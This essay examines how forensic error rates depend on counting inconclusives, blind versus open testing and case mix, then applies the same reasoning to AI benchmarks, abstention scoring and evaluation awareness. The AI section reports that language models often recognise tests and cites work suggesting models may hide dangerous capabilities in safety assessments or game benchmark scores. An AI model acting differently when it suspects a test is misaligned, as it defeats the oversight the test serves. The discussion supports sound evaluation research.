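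Dorfman and Valliant describe a study in which an algorithm reached a decision on every comparison and was wrong 1.25% of the time, while human examiners called 28.2% of a subset of the same comparisons inconclusive. If all of those count as errors, the examiners' overall error rate becomes 31.8%. Dorfman and Valliant hesitate to generalise from this result because the study covered only one type of mark on one model of gun. An examiner may also answer "inconclusive" either because she overlooked something she was trained to see or because her training could never have revealed it. In the second case, the weakness is in the method rather than the examiner.

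*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), by Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases its proposal on that difference. It separates conformance, which is whether the examiner followed the method, from performance, which is how well the method tells same-source pairs from different-source pairs. An inconclusive is never correct or incorrect in terms of performance, but it can be inappropriate in terms of conformance if the method's written criteria for a decision were met and the examiner declined to make one. An identification can also be correct but inappropriate if the examiner didn't follow the method.

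Firearms examiners can't yet use this division, because their standard of "sufficient agreement" is too vague for anyone to check whether a particular inconclusive answer violated it. Swofford and colleagues accept that, as a result, a laboratory without detailed written procedures can't show that its result came from a tested method.

### What belongs in the denominator?

The milder dispute, between 1.0% and 1.5%, has also arisen over handwriting. In one study, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, a reported false positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that leaving inconclusive decisions in the denominator effectively treats them as correct. Without them, the rate is 114 / 3,166, or 3.6%.

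Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, who ran the study, answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that inconclusives don't count as correct either, because they lower the share of cases that examiners get right. This is a good reply as long as both rates are reported together. The Ames study's false positive rate of 1.0% wouldn't mislead readers if it appeared beside the correct elimination rate of 65%, but on its own it makes it easy to assume that the other 99% of answers were right.

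Kukucka also objected that the researchers had counted only "definite" wrong answers and left out wrong answers of "probably the same writer". Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use the weaker wording to convey weaker support. That is true, but a wrong "probably" can still help to convict someone, so these errors need a separate published count.

*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) recalculates the error rates of several firearms studies in different ways and argues that laboratories and courts need different figures. A laboratory manager wants to know how often the whole process fails to give the right answer, which is 35% for different guns in the Ames study. A court has heard one particular answer and wants to know how often that answer is wrong. In the same study, 22 of the 1,097 identifications (2.0%) were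 wrong.

Swofford and colleagues object to the court's figure because, like the Justice Department's 0.40% for bullets, it depends on the researchers' mix of same-gun and different-gun comparisons. With equal numbers of each, the court's figure would have been about 1.0%.

Hofmann and colleagues also suggest treating inconclusives as eliminations, since in both cases the examiner has not identified the gun. For the Ames study, this leaves the false positive rate at 1.0% and raises the false negative rate from 0.4% to 1.4%. This approach suits a prosecutor's view of the evidence better than a defendant's, because only an elimination clears the gun, and the calculation credits examiners with 735 eliminations they never made.

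### What inconclusives can hide

Dorfman and Valliant have another objection to the 1.0% figure, which applies even if inconclusives aren't errors. They compare a study to an opinion poll. If a third of the people polled decline to say how they will vote, the pollster has to worry that they differ from those who answered. An examiner who says "inconclusive" has also declined to answer, perhaps because she was likely to get the comparison wrong.

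Examiners in a study know that an error will count against their profession, so they may answer "inconclusive" on a pair that they would have called a match in casework. If even 5% of the 735 inconclusives had been false identifications instead, the false positive rate would have risen from 1.0% to 2.7%. Nobody can tell from the study itself whether examiners were more cautious than in casework, but blind tests such as those in Houston's crime laboratory can help.

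The problem was worse in a second Ames study, which the FBI commissioned. Examiners compared 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns and made 20 false identifications, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusives. The error rate is 0.7% if inconclusives count as correct, 2.0% if they are excluded and 66% if they count as errors. Of the 256 examiners who received the first packet, 32% returned no results and another 32% dropped out before the end. Dorfman and Valliant conclude that such a study can only put bounds on the error rate, which here are 0.7% and 66%. That range is of little use to a judge, but it accurately reflects a study in which about two-thirds of the answers were inconclusive.

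Publishing the full table, with all three answers for both kinds of pair, avoids having to choose a formula. Swofford and colleagues show what a summary can lose by inventing two methods:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

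Methods 3 and 4 both have false positive and false negative rates of 1%, but Method 3 is much better at confirming a true match, and Method 4 is much better at clearing an innocent suspect. An inconclusive answer even has opposite implications under the two methods, since it is four times as common for different sources under Method 3 and four times as common for the same source under Method 4. A more extreme example is a method that always answers "inconclusive", which has an error rate of zero.

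### Hard items or cautious examiners?

The full table still doesn't explain why the inconclusives occurred. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) try to separate inconclusives that come from hard items from those that come from cautious examiners. In their example, eight examiners each judge the same four items, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive.

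In one version, two examiners call every item inconclusive and the other six decide every item. Each item then has the same share of inconclusives, 25%, so the items can't explain the differences. In the other version, all eight examiners call the same item inconclusive and decide the other three. Each examiner then has a 25% share, and the differences come from the item.

Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane measure how far. They work out each examiner's share of inconclusive answers and calculate the variance of those shares, a standard measure of how spread out they are. They do the same for the items. Then they calculate

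r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

and attribute that proportion of the inconclusives to the examiners. Adding these to the outright errors gives what they call a failure rate:

failure rate = (errors + r × inconclusives) / all answers

For example, among firearms examiners who were willing to eliminate guns based on fine marks, the variance on different-gun bullets was 0.122 between examiners and 0.044 between items, so r is about 0.74. About 0.8% of the answers were errors and 57.5% were inconclusive, so the failure rate is 0.8% + 0.74 × 57.5%, or about 43%.

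This calculation has a weakness, because examiners in these studies saw different items, and sometimes very few. An examiner who happened to get several bad bullets would look cautious. Luby and Kadane therefore also fit a model from educational testing, where students who sat different versions of an exam need comparable marks. It gives each examiner a tendency to decide, θ, and each item a tendency to be decidable, ζ. The probability of a definite answer is

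1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + ζ)))

When a decisive examiner judges a clear item, θ + ζ is high and the probability is near 1. When the sum is zero, the probability is one half. The model estimates all the tendencies together, and the variances of θ and ζ then replace the raw variances in r.

Luby and Kadane applied both versions to the FBI's fingerprint study and to the bullets in the second Ames study. The table gives their results for different-source pairs.

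| | Errors only | Failure rate, raw shares | Failure rate, model | Every inconclusive an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 0.1% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 21% |
| Bullets, examiners who made eliminations on fine marks | 0.8% | 43% | 51% | 58% |
| Bullets, examiners who never did | 0.4% | 26% | 99.5% | 100% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed about which prints were too hard to judge, so only a small share of their inconclusive answers count as errors. Most of the firearms examiners' inconclusive answers do count as errors, because those examiners disagreed much more about which comparisons were too hard.

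The last row shows how much the result depends on which examiners are compared. These examiners almost never reached a decision on different-gun bullets, so they hardly differed from one another, and the raw calculation attributed only a quarter of the inconclusives to them. The model compared them with all the other examiners and attributed nearly all of the inconclusives to them. If every examiner in a study were equally overcautious, there would be no such comparison to make, and r would be close to zero. Because r measures disagreement, it can't show whether the cautious examiners or the bold ones were using the evidence properly.

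The choice of items also affects r. A study whose items are all of similar difficulty has little item variance, so more of its inconclusives are attributed to the examiners, even if they behave as they would in a more varied study. Luby and Kadane acknowledge this, and present r partly as a way to compare studies. Calculating r also requires each examiner's answer to each item, which most studies don't publish. The first Ames study didn't, so r can't be calculated for its 735 inconclusives from the published results.

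In *'Inconclusives'*, a commentary published in April 2026, Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns but doubts the failure rate. He asks how a proportion of inconclusives can be errors if no individual one can be. He suspects that the rate reintroduces the idea that inconclusives can be errors without saying so. He also objects to calling items inconclusive, because the word describes an examiner's response to, for example, a pair of bullets that is hard to judge.

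The second objection is mostly about wording, and Luby and Kadane's model already treats an item's difficulty separately from the examiner's answer. The first is more serious. Epidemiologists can estimate how many lung cancers smoking caused without knowing which ones, but each of those cancers either would or would not have occurred without smoking. Similarly, the failure rate makes sense only if there is a fact about whether an examiner should have decided, which Arkes and Koehler deny. Without such a fact, it is safer to read r as a measure of inconsistency and leave it out of any error rate.

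Biedermann would rather abolish the three answers (identification, elimination and inconclusive) and have examiners report how strongly the marks support one source over two, which is information the three-way scale discards. In *How to make better forensic decisions*, an inconclusive is any case that falls between two cut-offs, one for identification and one for elimination. An examiner who moves the cut-offs further apart will make fewer errors and give more inconclusives, without becoming any better at comparing bullets.

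### When an AI system declines to answer

AI developers can move a similar cut-off, which is how confident a model must be before it answers, and for years their tests encouraged them to set it too low. Most tests of language models report overall accuracy, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that this rewards guessing. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, but is certain to score zero if it says "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know.

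A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average p − k(1 − p). That is more than zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess is worthwhile at any chance of success. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90% likely. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the test's instructions, so that the model can use it to decide when to answer. A model that estimates its chances well would then no longer lose points by declining to answer when unsure, though the change can't help a model that estimates them badly.

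OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside that paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. Both models are now out of date, but a table that ranked today's models by accuracy alone would hide the same kind of difference.

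Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers, but confusion over denominators remains. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched one called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, got slightly more than half the questions right and about 41% wrong. Its hallucination rate was 88%, because when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. That rate is easy to mistake for the share of all questions it got wrong.

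### Error against share answered

Suppose system A answers every question and gets 10% wrong, while system B answers 60% of questions and gets 2% of those wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, A gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. B gives 588 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and leaves 400 unanswered. B's advertised error rate is one-fifth of A's, but B gives 312 fewer right answers.

Whether A or B is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. B gives 88 fewer wrong answers than A but leaves 400 more questions unanswered, so it is better if a wrong answer is more than 400 / 88, or about 4.5, times as bad as an unanswered question. A programmer who can test a suggested line of code in seconds should probably choose A. A pharmacist asking whether two drugs are safe together should choose B, because she might not notice a wrong answer but can look up anything B leaves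 unanswered.

A and B could also be the same system with different settings. Many systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. A tester can sort the answers from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate for the top 20%, the top 40% and so on. Plotting these error rates against the share of questions answered gives an error-coverage curve. Here is an invented system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 questions, most of them when it is least confident.

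| Share answered | Wrong answers so far | Error rate among answers | Error rate in the last 200 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 12 | 2% | 4% |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 14% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 30% |

The 60% row is system B and the 100% row is system A. A vendor could truthfully advertise any error rate from 0.5% to 10%, and customers could tell which setting they were getting only from the share answered.

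The last column is the one to use when choosing a setting. For a customer who considers a wrong answer five times as bad as no answer, another 200 answers are worth having if fewer than one in five is wrong. This is true up to an answer rate of 80%, where 14% of the added answers are wrong, but not for the final 200. The best setting for this customer is therefore 80%, rather than A or B.

Abstaining lowers the error rate on answered questions only if the system's confidence scores tend to be lower for wrong answers. If the scores were meaningless, declining 400 of 1,000 questions would be like declining 400 at random. The system would still get about 60 of the remaining 600 wrong, and the curve would be flat at 10%. Low coverage also leaves less evidence. By the 3/n rule, a system that answers only 60 of 1,000 test questions and gets them all right has an upper 95% confidence limit of about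 5% on its error rate, compared with 0.3% if it had answered all 1,000 correctly.

Comparing two systems therefore requires their error rates at the same coverage, or both full curves of error rate against coverage. One system may have a lower error rate at 60% coverage and a higher one at 95%, in which case the better system depends on how much coverage a user needs.

### Refusals, timeouts and cases passed to a person

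An AI system can leave a question unanswered for reasons other than doubt. It may refuse because a safety rule forbids the topic, run out of time, or pass the case to a person. In each case the user gets no answer from the system, so all of them belong in the count of unanswered questions. A vendor who removes them as technical failures will overstate coverage. If B's 400 unanswered questions include 50 refusals and 20 timeouts, dropping those 70 from the total raises its coverage from 60% to 65%. The error rate may also look better than it should, because long and complicated cases are the most likely to run out of time.

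Unlike a firearms examiner's inconclusive, an AI system's refusal can sometimes be right or wrong. Test designers can write requests that the system ought to refuse, or ask for a patient's blood type when the record doesn't give it. Declining is then the correct answer, and inventing a blood type is an error. Dror and Scurich wanted this third kind of ground truth for bullets, and test designers can provide it for AI systems because they decide what is in the record. Tests should report results on these questions separately, because a system that declines everything would answer them all correctly.

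Testers also need a rule for scoring partial answers such as "It is probably X, but check", which resembles the handwriting examiner's "probably". A tester who counts such an answer as correct when X is right but as an abstention when X is wrong will understate the system's error rate.

When the system passes cases to a person, the relevant error rate is that of the system and the person combined. Suppose a member of staff handles the 400 questions that B leaves and gets 5% of them wrong. That adds 20 errors to B's 12, for a total of 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%. Together they make fewer errors than A if the person gets fewer than 22% of the 400 wrong. That may be difficult, because these questions were the hardest for the system, and a person's error rate on ordinary questions will be a poor guide to them. The comparison also leaves out the person's labour, which comes to 20 hours at three minutes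 per question. A system that hands over its hardest cases can achieve a low error rate largely through the work of the people who receive them.

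## Do results change when the test is known to be a test?

The examiners in both Ames studies knew that researchers would score their answers. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, explain that the law protecting human subjects requires researchers to tell people they are in a study. A laboratory checking its own work has more freedom. In December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began slipping invented cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary workload.

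### How Houston hides its tests

In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe a programme run by a quality division that is separate from the examiners. The division's staff take a suspect's name from a fake-name website, choose a street address from an online map and get a case number from the police records system. The request for analysis must carry a real officer's name, because examiners can see who sent it. The bullets come from guns that the police are about to destroy, guns that staff own, or the laboratory's reference collection. If a case involves several guns, staff can mark the bullets with an ultraviolet pen so they can check later which gun fired each one.

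Real evidence is hard to imitate. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director, has written that it is likely to be "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual" (quoted in Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023, *Science, evidence, law, and justice*). But a bullet fired into a tank for a test comes out clean. One examiner recognised a mock case because the gun smelled too old.

The laboratory needs to know when examiners recognise a blind test, so it gives a gift card to any examiner who spots one. An examiner who mistakes a real case for a test owes Stout a dollar, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts in the six participating disciplines completed 901 blind test cases and recognised only 51 as tests.

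In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) reported the results of 51 cases that 11 examiners had completed by June 2021. The comparisons with a known answer had these results:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 0 | 106 | 37 | 143 |

The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations. Two examiners had to agree on every answer, so the test covered the verification step that the Justice Department said black-box studies leave out. But only 37 different-gun comparisons ended in a decision, so by the 3/n rule, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate is about 8% of decisions, or 2% if inconclusives are counted. Those limits are optimistic because the comparisons were not independent, since the same bullet could appear in several of them.

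Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons, or 42.5%. Neuman and colleagues give 40.3% because their denominator includes 29 fragments and other items unfit for comparison. They lost the ground truth for another 12 comparisons because someone forgot to mark the bullets or the ink rubbed off.

### What happened when examiners noticed

Stout, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and others later wrote *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), which compared tests that examiners had recognised with tests they hadn't. The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they know someone is observing them. Three of the 11 examiners had spotted tests. Undark reports that examiners who realised they were working on a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive".

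That wording normally describes a relative increase, for example from 40% to 57%. An increase of 43.5 percentage points would be from 40% to 83.5%. Undark doesn't give the counts behind the figure, so readers can't judge how easily chance could have produced it. The paper's explanation for the increase is that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" on a test avoids the risk of an error.

Scurich and his co-authors also compared casework with open studies, in which examiners know they are taking a test. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, examiners estimated that about 20% of their casework was inconclusive. In open studies, the share has exceeded 50%. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the one within Houston, because the 20% is volunteers' estimate of their own work and counts cases, whereas the studies count comparisons. One damaged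 bullet can produce several inconclusive comparisons in a single case.

Difficulty could also explain much of the gap. Houston's examiners apparently thought most of the mock cases were real, and they still answered "inconclusive" 42.5% of the time. The laboratory had deliberately made many of those cases hard, so its hidden tests look more like the open studies than like the casework in the survey.

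The comparison within Houston avoids most of these problems, but the tests that examiners recognised were not a random selection. The three examiners who spotted tests may have been unusually cautious anyway. An examiner stuck on a difficult comparison also has more time to notice something odd about the evidence. Either would raise the inconclusive rate on recognised tests even if recognition itself had no effect.

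Other researchers disputed the paper. Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run his own study of firearms examiners, told Undark that "a number of issues" prevented firm conclusions, but he wouldn't discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. He also thought that setting one laboratory's tests against national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Stout himself was cautious because he had designed the tests for quality control and they covered only 11 of perhaps 900 examiners nationwide. The journal's editor said it had opened an investigation after people raised concerns, but no outcome is public.

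Itiel Dror, who has argued that inconclusives can be errors, drew a far stronger conclusion in a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, writing that the Houston data "refutes the validity of the entire enterprise of the black-box studies" conducted so far. This goes too far, because Houston's examiners made no false identifications, whether or not they recognised the tests. The data are evidence that awareness of being tested changes how often examiners reach a definite conclusion, but not that it changes how often they are wrong.

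The first Ames study shows how much this could matter. Suppose knowing about the test had raised the number of inconclusive answers by 43.5%. Unaware examiners would then have given about 512 inconclusives on different-gun pairs instead of 735, and made 223 more decisions. If they erred as often on those as on their other decisions, the false positive rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.2%. If they got a quarter of them wrong, it would be 3.6%, and if they got every one wrong, 11%. An open study can still put an upper limit on the error rate, but that limit is higher than the published figure suggests.

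Knowing about a test can also make examiners less careful about declaring a match. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 commercial proficiency test in which examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun. None of the bullets came from that gun, and one was obviously different. On the other three, examiners gave 161 false identifications in 840 answers (19.2%). Some later explained that they had assumed the test must contain a match.

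The direction of the effect depends on what people expect from the test, and its size varies. Scurich calls the Hawthorne effect "ubiquitous", whereas *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* describes the term as ambiguous and vague. Hospitals have measured one version of the effect fairly well. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, staff compliance with hand-washing rules differed by 24 percentage points between open and covert observation, and earlier studies found differences of 7 to 34 points.

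### Can an AI model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, shown in its words or behaviour, that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives examples of both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their precise purpose. The older Claude 3 Opus, asked only to retrieve information, remarked without prompting that it might be in a test.

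*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) is a systematic study of the question, and its title states its conclusion.

Researchers can also record the numbers that a network computes while it reads a prompt, then train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from those numbers whether the prompt came from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tried this on six models, and the probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, such a probe would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

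*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness rose with size along a power law. If that trend continues, the problem will get worse as models grow. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but they used different measures, so their results are hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring it in frontier models.

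A probe that separates test questions from real requests shows that the network contains information distinguishing the two, but the model may never use it. The probe may also just be detecting that test questions are often tidier, so its success doesn't prove that the model "knows" it is being tested.

### Does recognition change the error rate?

Recognising a test makes a model's published error rate misleading only if it changes how often the model is wrong. A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise, or it can behave differently, say by writing longer answers, and still make the same number of mistakes.

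There is better evidence that models recognise tests than that they behave differently in them. The evidence for recognition covers ordinary tasks as well as safety tests, as the Claude 3 Opus example shows, while research on changed behaviour has concentrated on safety. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably* cites work suggesting that models may conceal dangerous capabilities during safety assessments, or alter their answers to reach a desired benchmark score. Training that rewarded a model for looking safe could make it act differently in a safety test. Such training is less likely to change its answer when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol, because the best answer is the same whether or not the question is a test. So far, it is mostly conjecture that recognising a test lowers the error rate on ordinary questions.

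If results do change, the most plausible reason is that the model abstains less often. Many benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that recognised a benchmark might guess where it would give a customer that answer. This would be the reverse of what Houston's examiners seem to have done. The test would then overstate both the model's accuracy in use and its rate of wrong answers.

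If test questions and real requests are otherwise alike, the size of the distortion is

test error rate − real error rate = (a − b) × (s − u)

Here a is the share of test questions that the model treats as part of a test, and b is the share of real requests that it treats that way. Its error rate is s when it treats a question or request as part of a test and u when it doesn't. If a is 60%, b is 10%, s is 8% and u is 10%, the test will show an error rate of 8.8%, but the error rate on real requests will be 9.8%. If a and b were equal, the two error rates would be the same.

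Researchers can measure s and u much better for software than Houston could for people. They can write each question in two forms, one that looks like an exam question and another like a customer's message, and randomly choose which form the model sees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 12%, they would need about 3,800 questions in each form. Giving the model both forms of every question, in separate sessions, would usually reduce that number. The two forms must ask for exactly the same thing, or the experiment will measure the effect of the wording instead.

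### Testing without announcing it

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to check real work after the system has done it. A hospital could draw a random sample of last month's AI summaries and have doctors compare them with the records. There was no test for the model to detect, and the sample reflects the mix of cases the system handles in use. But there is no answer key, so the doctors must work out each correct answer themselves. Later evidence sometimes settles the question, such as a biopsy that confirms a diagnosis, but only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy.

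Reviewers also have to read private material. If patients or customers can refuse, the sample will contain only those who agreed, and their cases may be easier or harder than the rest. Volunteered records can be skewed in the same way. *EvalDetectBench* cites DataClaw, a tool that lets programmers publish their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but programmers working on a bank's confidential software are unlikely to publish theirs.

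A developer can also replay past requests through a new model to estimate its error rate before any customer is exposed to its mistakes. By then, some of the right answers may be known. Replaying works best for single questions. In a conversation, the customer's second message responded to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after the new model's answer. An agent that searches the web or edits files needs a copy of those pages and files as they were at the time of the original request. Protecting privacy can also make the test recognizable, because a medical record with every name blacked out no longer looks like a real request.

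Planting invented cases in live work, as Houston does, solves the problem of knowing the correct answers. A hospital could add fictitious patients whose records contain a known drug allergy and check whether the AI summary mentions it. If the doctors don't know which patients are fictitious, the test also measures how often they catch the software's mistakes. An outside tester can do something similar by buying an ordinary account and sending questions with known answers, which keeps the vendor from giving the test questions special treatment.

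An AI system can be given many more blind tests than a forensic laboratory. Houston's target from mid-2018 was one mock firearms case a month. A hospital system that planted 50 fictitious records a day would have 3,000 after two months, enough to support an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate if the AI made no errors. Those records would still take doctors' time away from real patients, and someone would have to make sure that a fictitious patient never received a bed or a bill. Houston similarly keeps its mock bullets out of the national ballistics database. It also limits its mock fingerprint cases to property and nonviolent crimes so that examiners won't search the state and federal databases, where they would find the laboratory's own staff.

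Planted records also have to look real. Before using them, a tester can mix them with genuine records and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the planted records are probably realistic. If it succeeds, she can find out which details gave them away, much as Houston's crime lab does by offering gift cards to analysts who spot planted cases.

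## Does an error rate carry over from test cases to real ones?

Even if nobody can tell a planted record from a genuine one, a test will give the wrong error rate if it contains the wrong proportion of hard cases. Suppose a program that reads invoices gets 2% of clean documents wrong and 20% of poor scans. If poor scans make up 10% of the test, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

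In an office where 60% of the invoices are poor scans, the same program's error rate is

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

The program hasn't changed. The difference comes entirely from the case mix, which is the proportions of easy, hard and otherwise different cases.

A buyer can do this calculation, called reweighting, if the vendor publishes the error rate for each kind of document. She multiplies each rate by that kind's share of her own documents and adds the results. To estimate the shares, she only has to sort a random sample of her documents into clean and poor, which is much quicker than working out the right answer for each one. With a sample of 200, her estimate of 60% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, so the predicted error rate would lie between about 11.5% and 14%.

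The vendor's rate for poor scans may be a bigger source of uncertainty. A test of 1,000 documents with 10% poor scans contains only 100 of them. If the program gets 20 of those wrong, the 95% confidence interval for poor scans runs from about 13% to 29%, so the office's overall error rate could be from about 8% to 18%. A tester who expects some customers to have many poor scans should include extra ones in the test and reweight the results afterwards.

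Case mix can also reverse a comparison between two products.

| | Clean documents | Poor scans | Test with 10% poor scans | Office with 60% poor scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Program B | 3% | 15% | 4.2% | 10.2% |

Program A does better on the test, but the office should buy Program B. A is better only for customers with less than a sixth of their scans in poor condition.

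### Are the test bullets too easy?

Firearms studies also mix easy and hard comparisons. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports how 49 examiners did on 3,156 comparisons of bullets that varied in damage, ammunition and type of gun. When two bullets had different calibres, the examiners answered "elimination" in all but three comparisons. Every false identification involved bullets of the same calibre, with the same number and width of grooves. A researcher could therefore lower the false positive rate by adding pairs with different calibres.

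The Bullet Black Box Working Group, a panel made up largely of firearms examiners, reviewed these results in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025). The panel strongly cautioned against quoting an overall rate from the study, because it would average over "an arbitrary mix" of guns, ammunition and damage that may differ from any laboratory's casework. Laboratories can't reweight the results to match their own cases either, because the study was too small to give a precise rate for any particular combination of gun and ammunition.

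A method's false positive rate depends on which non-matches it is tested on, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. For example, a test that easily distinguishes cancer patients from healthy students may do much worse on people who have a different disease with similar symptoms. People often treat the rate as fixed because it doesn't depend on how many true matches there are.

Gutierrez (2024), in *Bowling with Bumper Rails*, argues that firearms examiners have achieved false positive rates below 2% only by avoiding hard comparisons. He is a law professor who previously challenged firearms evidence for the public defender in Chicago, and he wants courts to stop admitting it. He mainly objects that researchers rarely look for close non-matches, samples from different sources that happen to look very alike. The four studies behind the rates that most courts cite used 38 barrels for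 bullets and 98 guns for cartridge cases, in a country with about 393 million guns.

He compares two studies of Glock pistols, which tend to leave clear marks. One used eight guns and made no effort to find similar-looking pairs, and its participants needed about seven minutes per comparison. The other, by Mattijssen and colleagues in the Netherlands, used 200 Glocks and included pairs that were difficult for a comparison algorithm. Its false positive rate was 10.8%, excluding inconclusive results. Fingerprint researchers have also found that errors are more common on difficult pairs. Examiners made false identifications 15.9% and 28.1% of the time on two especially deceptive pairs of prints, compared with roughly one in several hundred in the FBI's study.

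These results show that close non-matches cause far more errors than ordinary ones. Gutierrez also says that the higher rates are better estimates of the error rate in casework, but that doesn't follow, because pairs chosen for confusing an algorithm are no more typical than pairs chosen at random from eight guns. The Dutch examiners also worked only from photographs of one type of mark. Some of his most striking figures are upper confidence limits. His 21.1%, for example, comes from a study with one false identification. A limit that high implies only about 24 decisions on different-gun pairs, so the observed rate was about 4%.

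Estimating the error rate in casework requires knowing how often examiners meet close non-matches, which nobody knows. Suppose examiners wrongly match 1.5% of ordinary different-gun pairs, as in the first Ames study, and 10.8% of close non-matches. The overall rate would be 2.0% if close non-matches made up one in twenty of the different-gun pairs they decide, and 6.2% if they made up half.

The proportion of deceptive non-matches among the cases examiners see is probably rising. American police enter images of cartridge cases into a national database, which searches several million others for similar marks and returns possible matches, or leads, for an examiner to confirm. Gutierrez reports that the database has produced about 640,000 leads in its 25-year history, 189,000 of them in 2022. Because the search picks out the cartridge cases that look most alike, it will also find the non-matches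 that are easiest to mistake for matches. An examiner's false positive rate could therefore rise even if her skill doesn't decline.

### How many guns are enough?

The broadest critique of these studies comes from four statisticians. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and found the same five flaws in nearly all of them:

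- The researchers didn't calculate beforehand how many guns, examiners and samples they needed.
- The guns, ammunition, examiners and conditions didn't represent the full range of casework.
- The error rates counted inconclusives as correct or ignored them.
- The confidence intervals were missing or left out important sources of variation.
- The researchers didn't properly account for missing answers.

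None of the 28 studies reported using damaged or corroded guns, so their error rates may not apply to a rusty pistol that police pull from a river. Even new guns of the same model differ a lot. The second Ames study used 27 Beretta pistols of one model. Examiners rated none of the same-gun comparisons of cartridge cases as hard for one pistol, and 62% as hard for another. On different-gun comparisons, the share of eliminations ranged from 26% to 86% across pistols.

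Allowing for this variation widens the confidence interval. The second Ames study reported a false positive rate of 0.93% for cartridge cases, with a 95% interval from 0.55% to 1.57%. That interval is narrow because the study included thousands of comparisons, but they all came from 37 guns. Cuellar and colleagues calculated that an interval that allows for differences between guns would extend to at least 18%.

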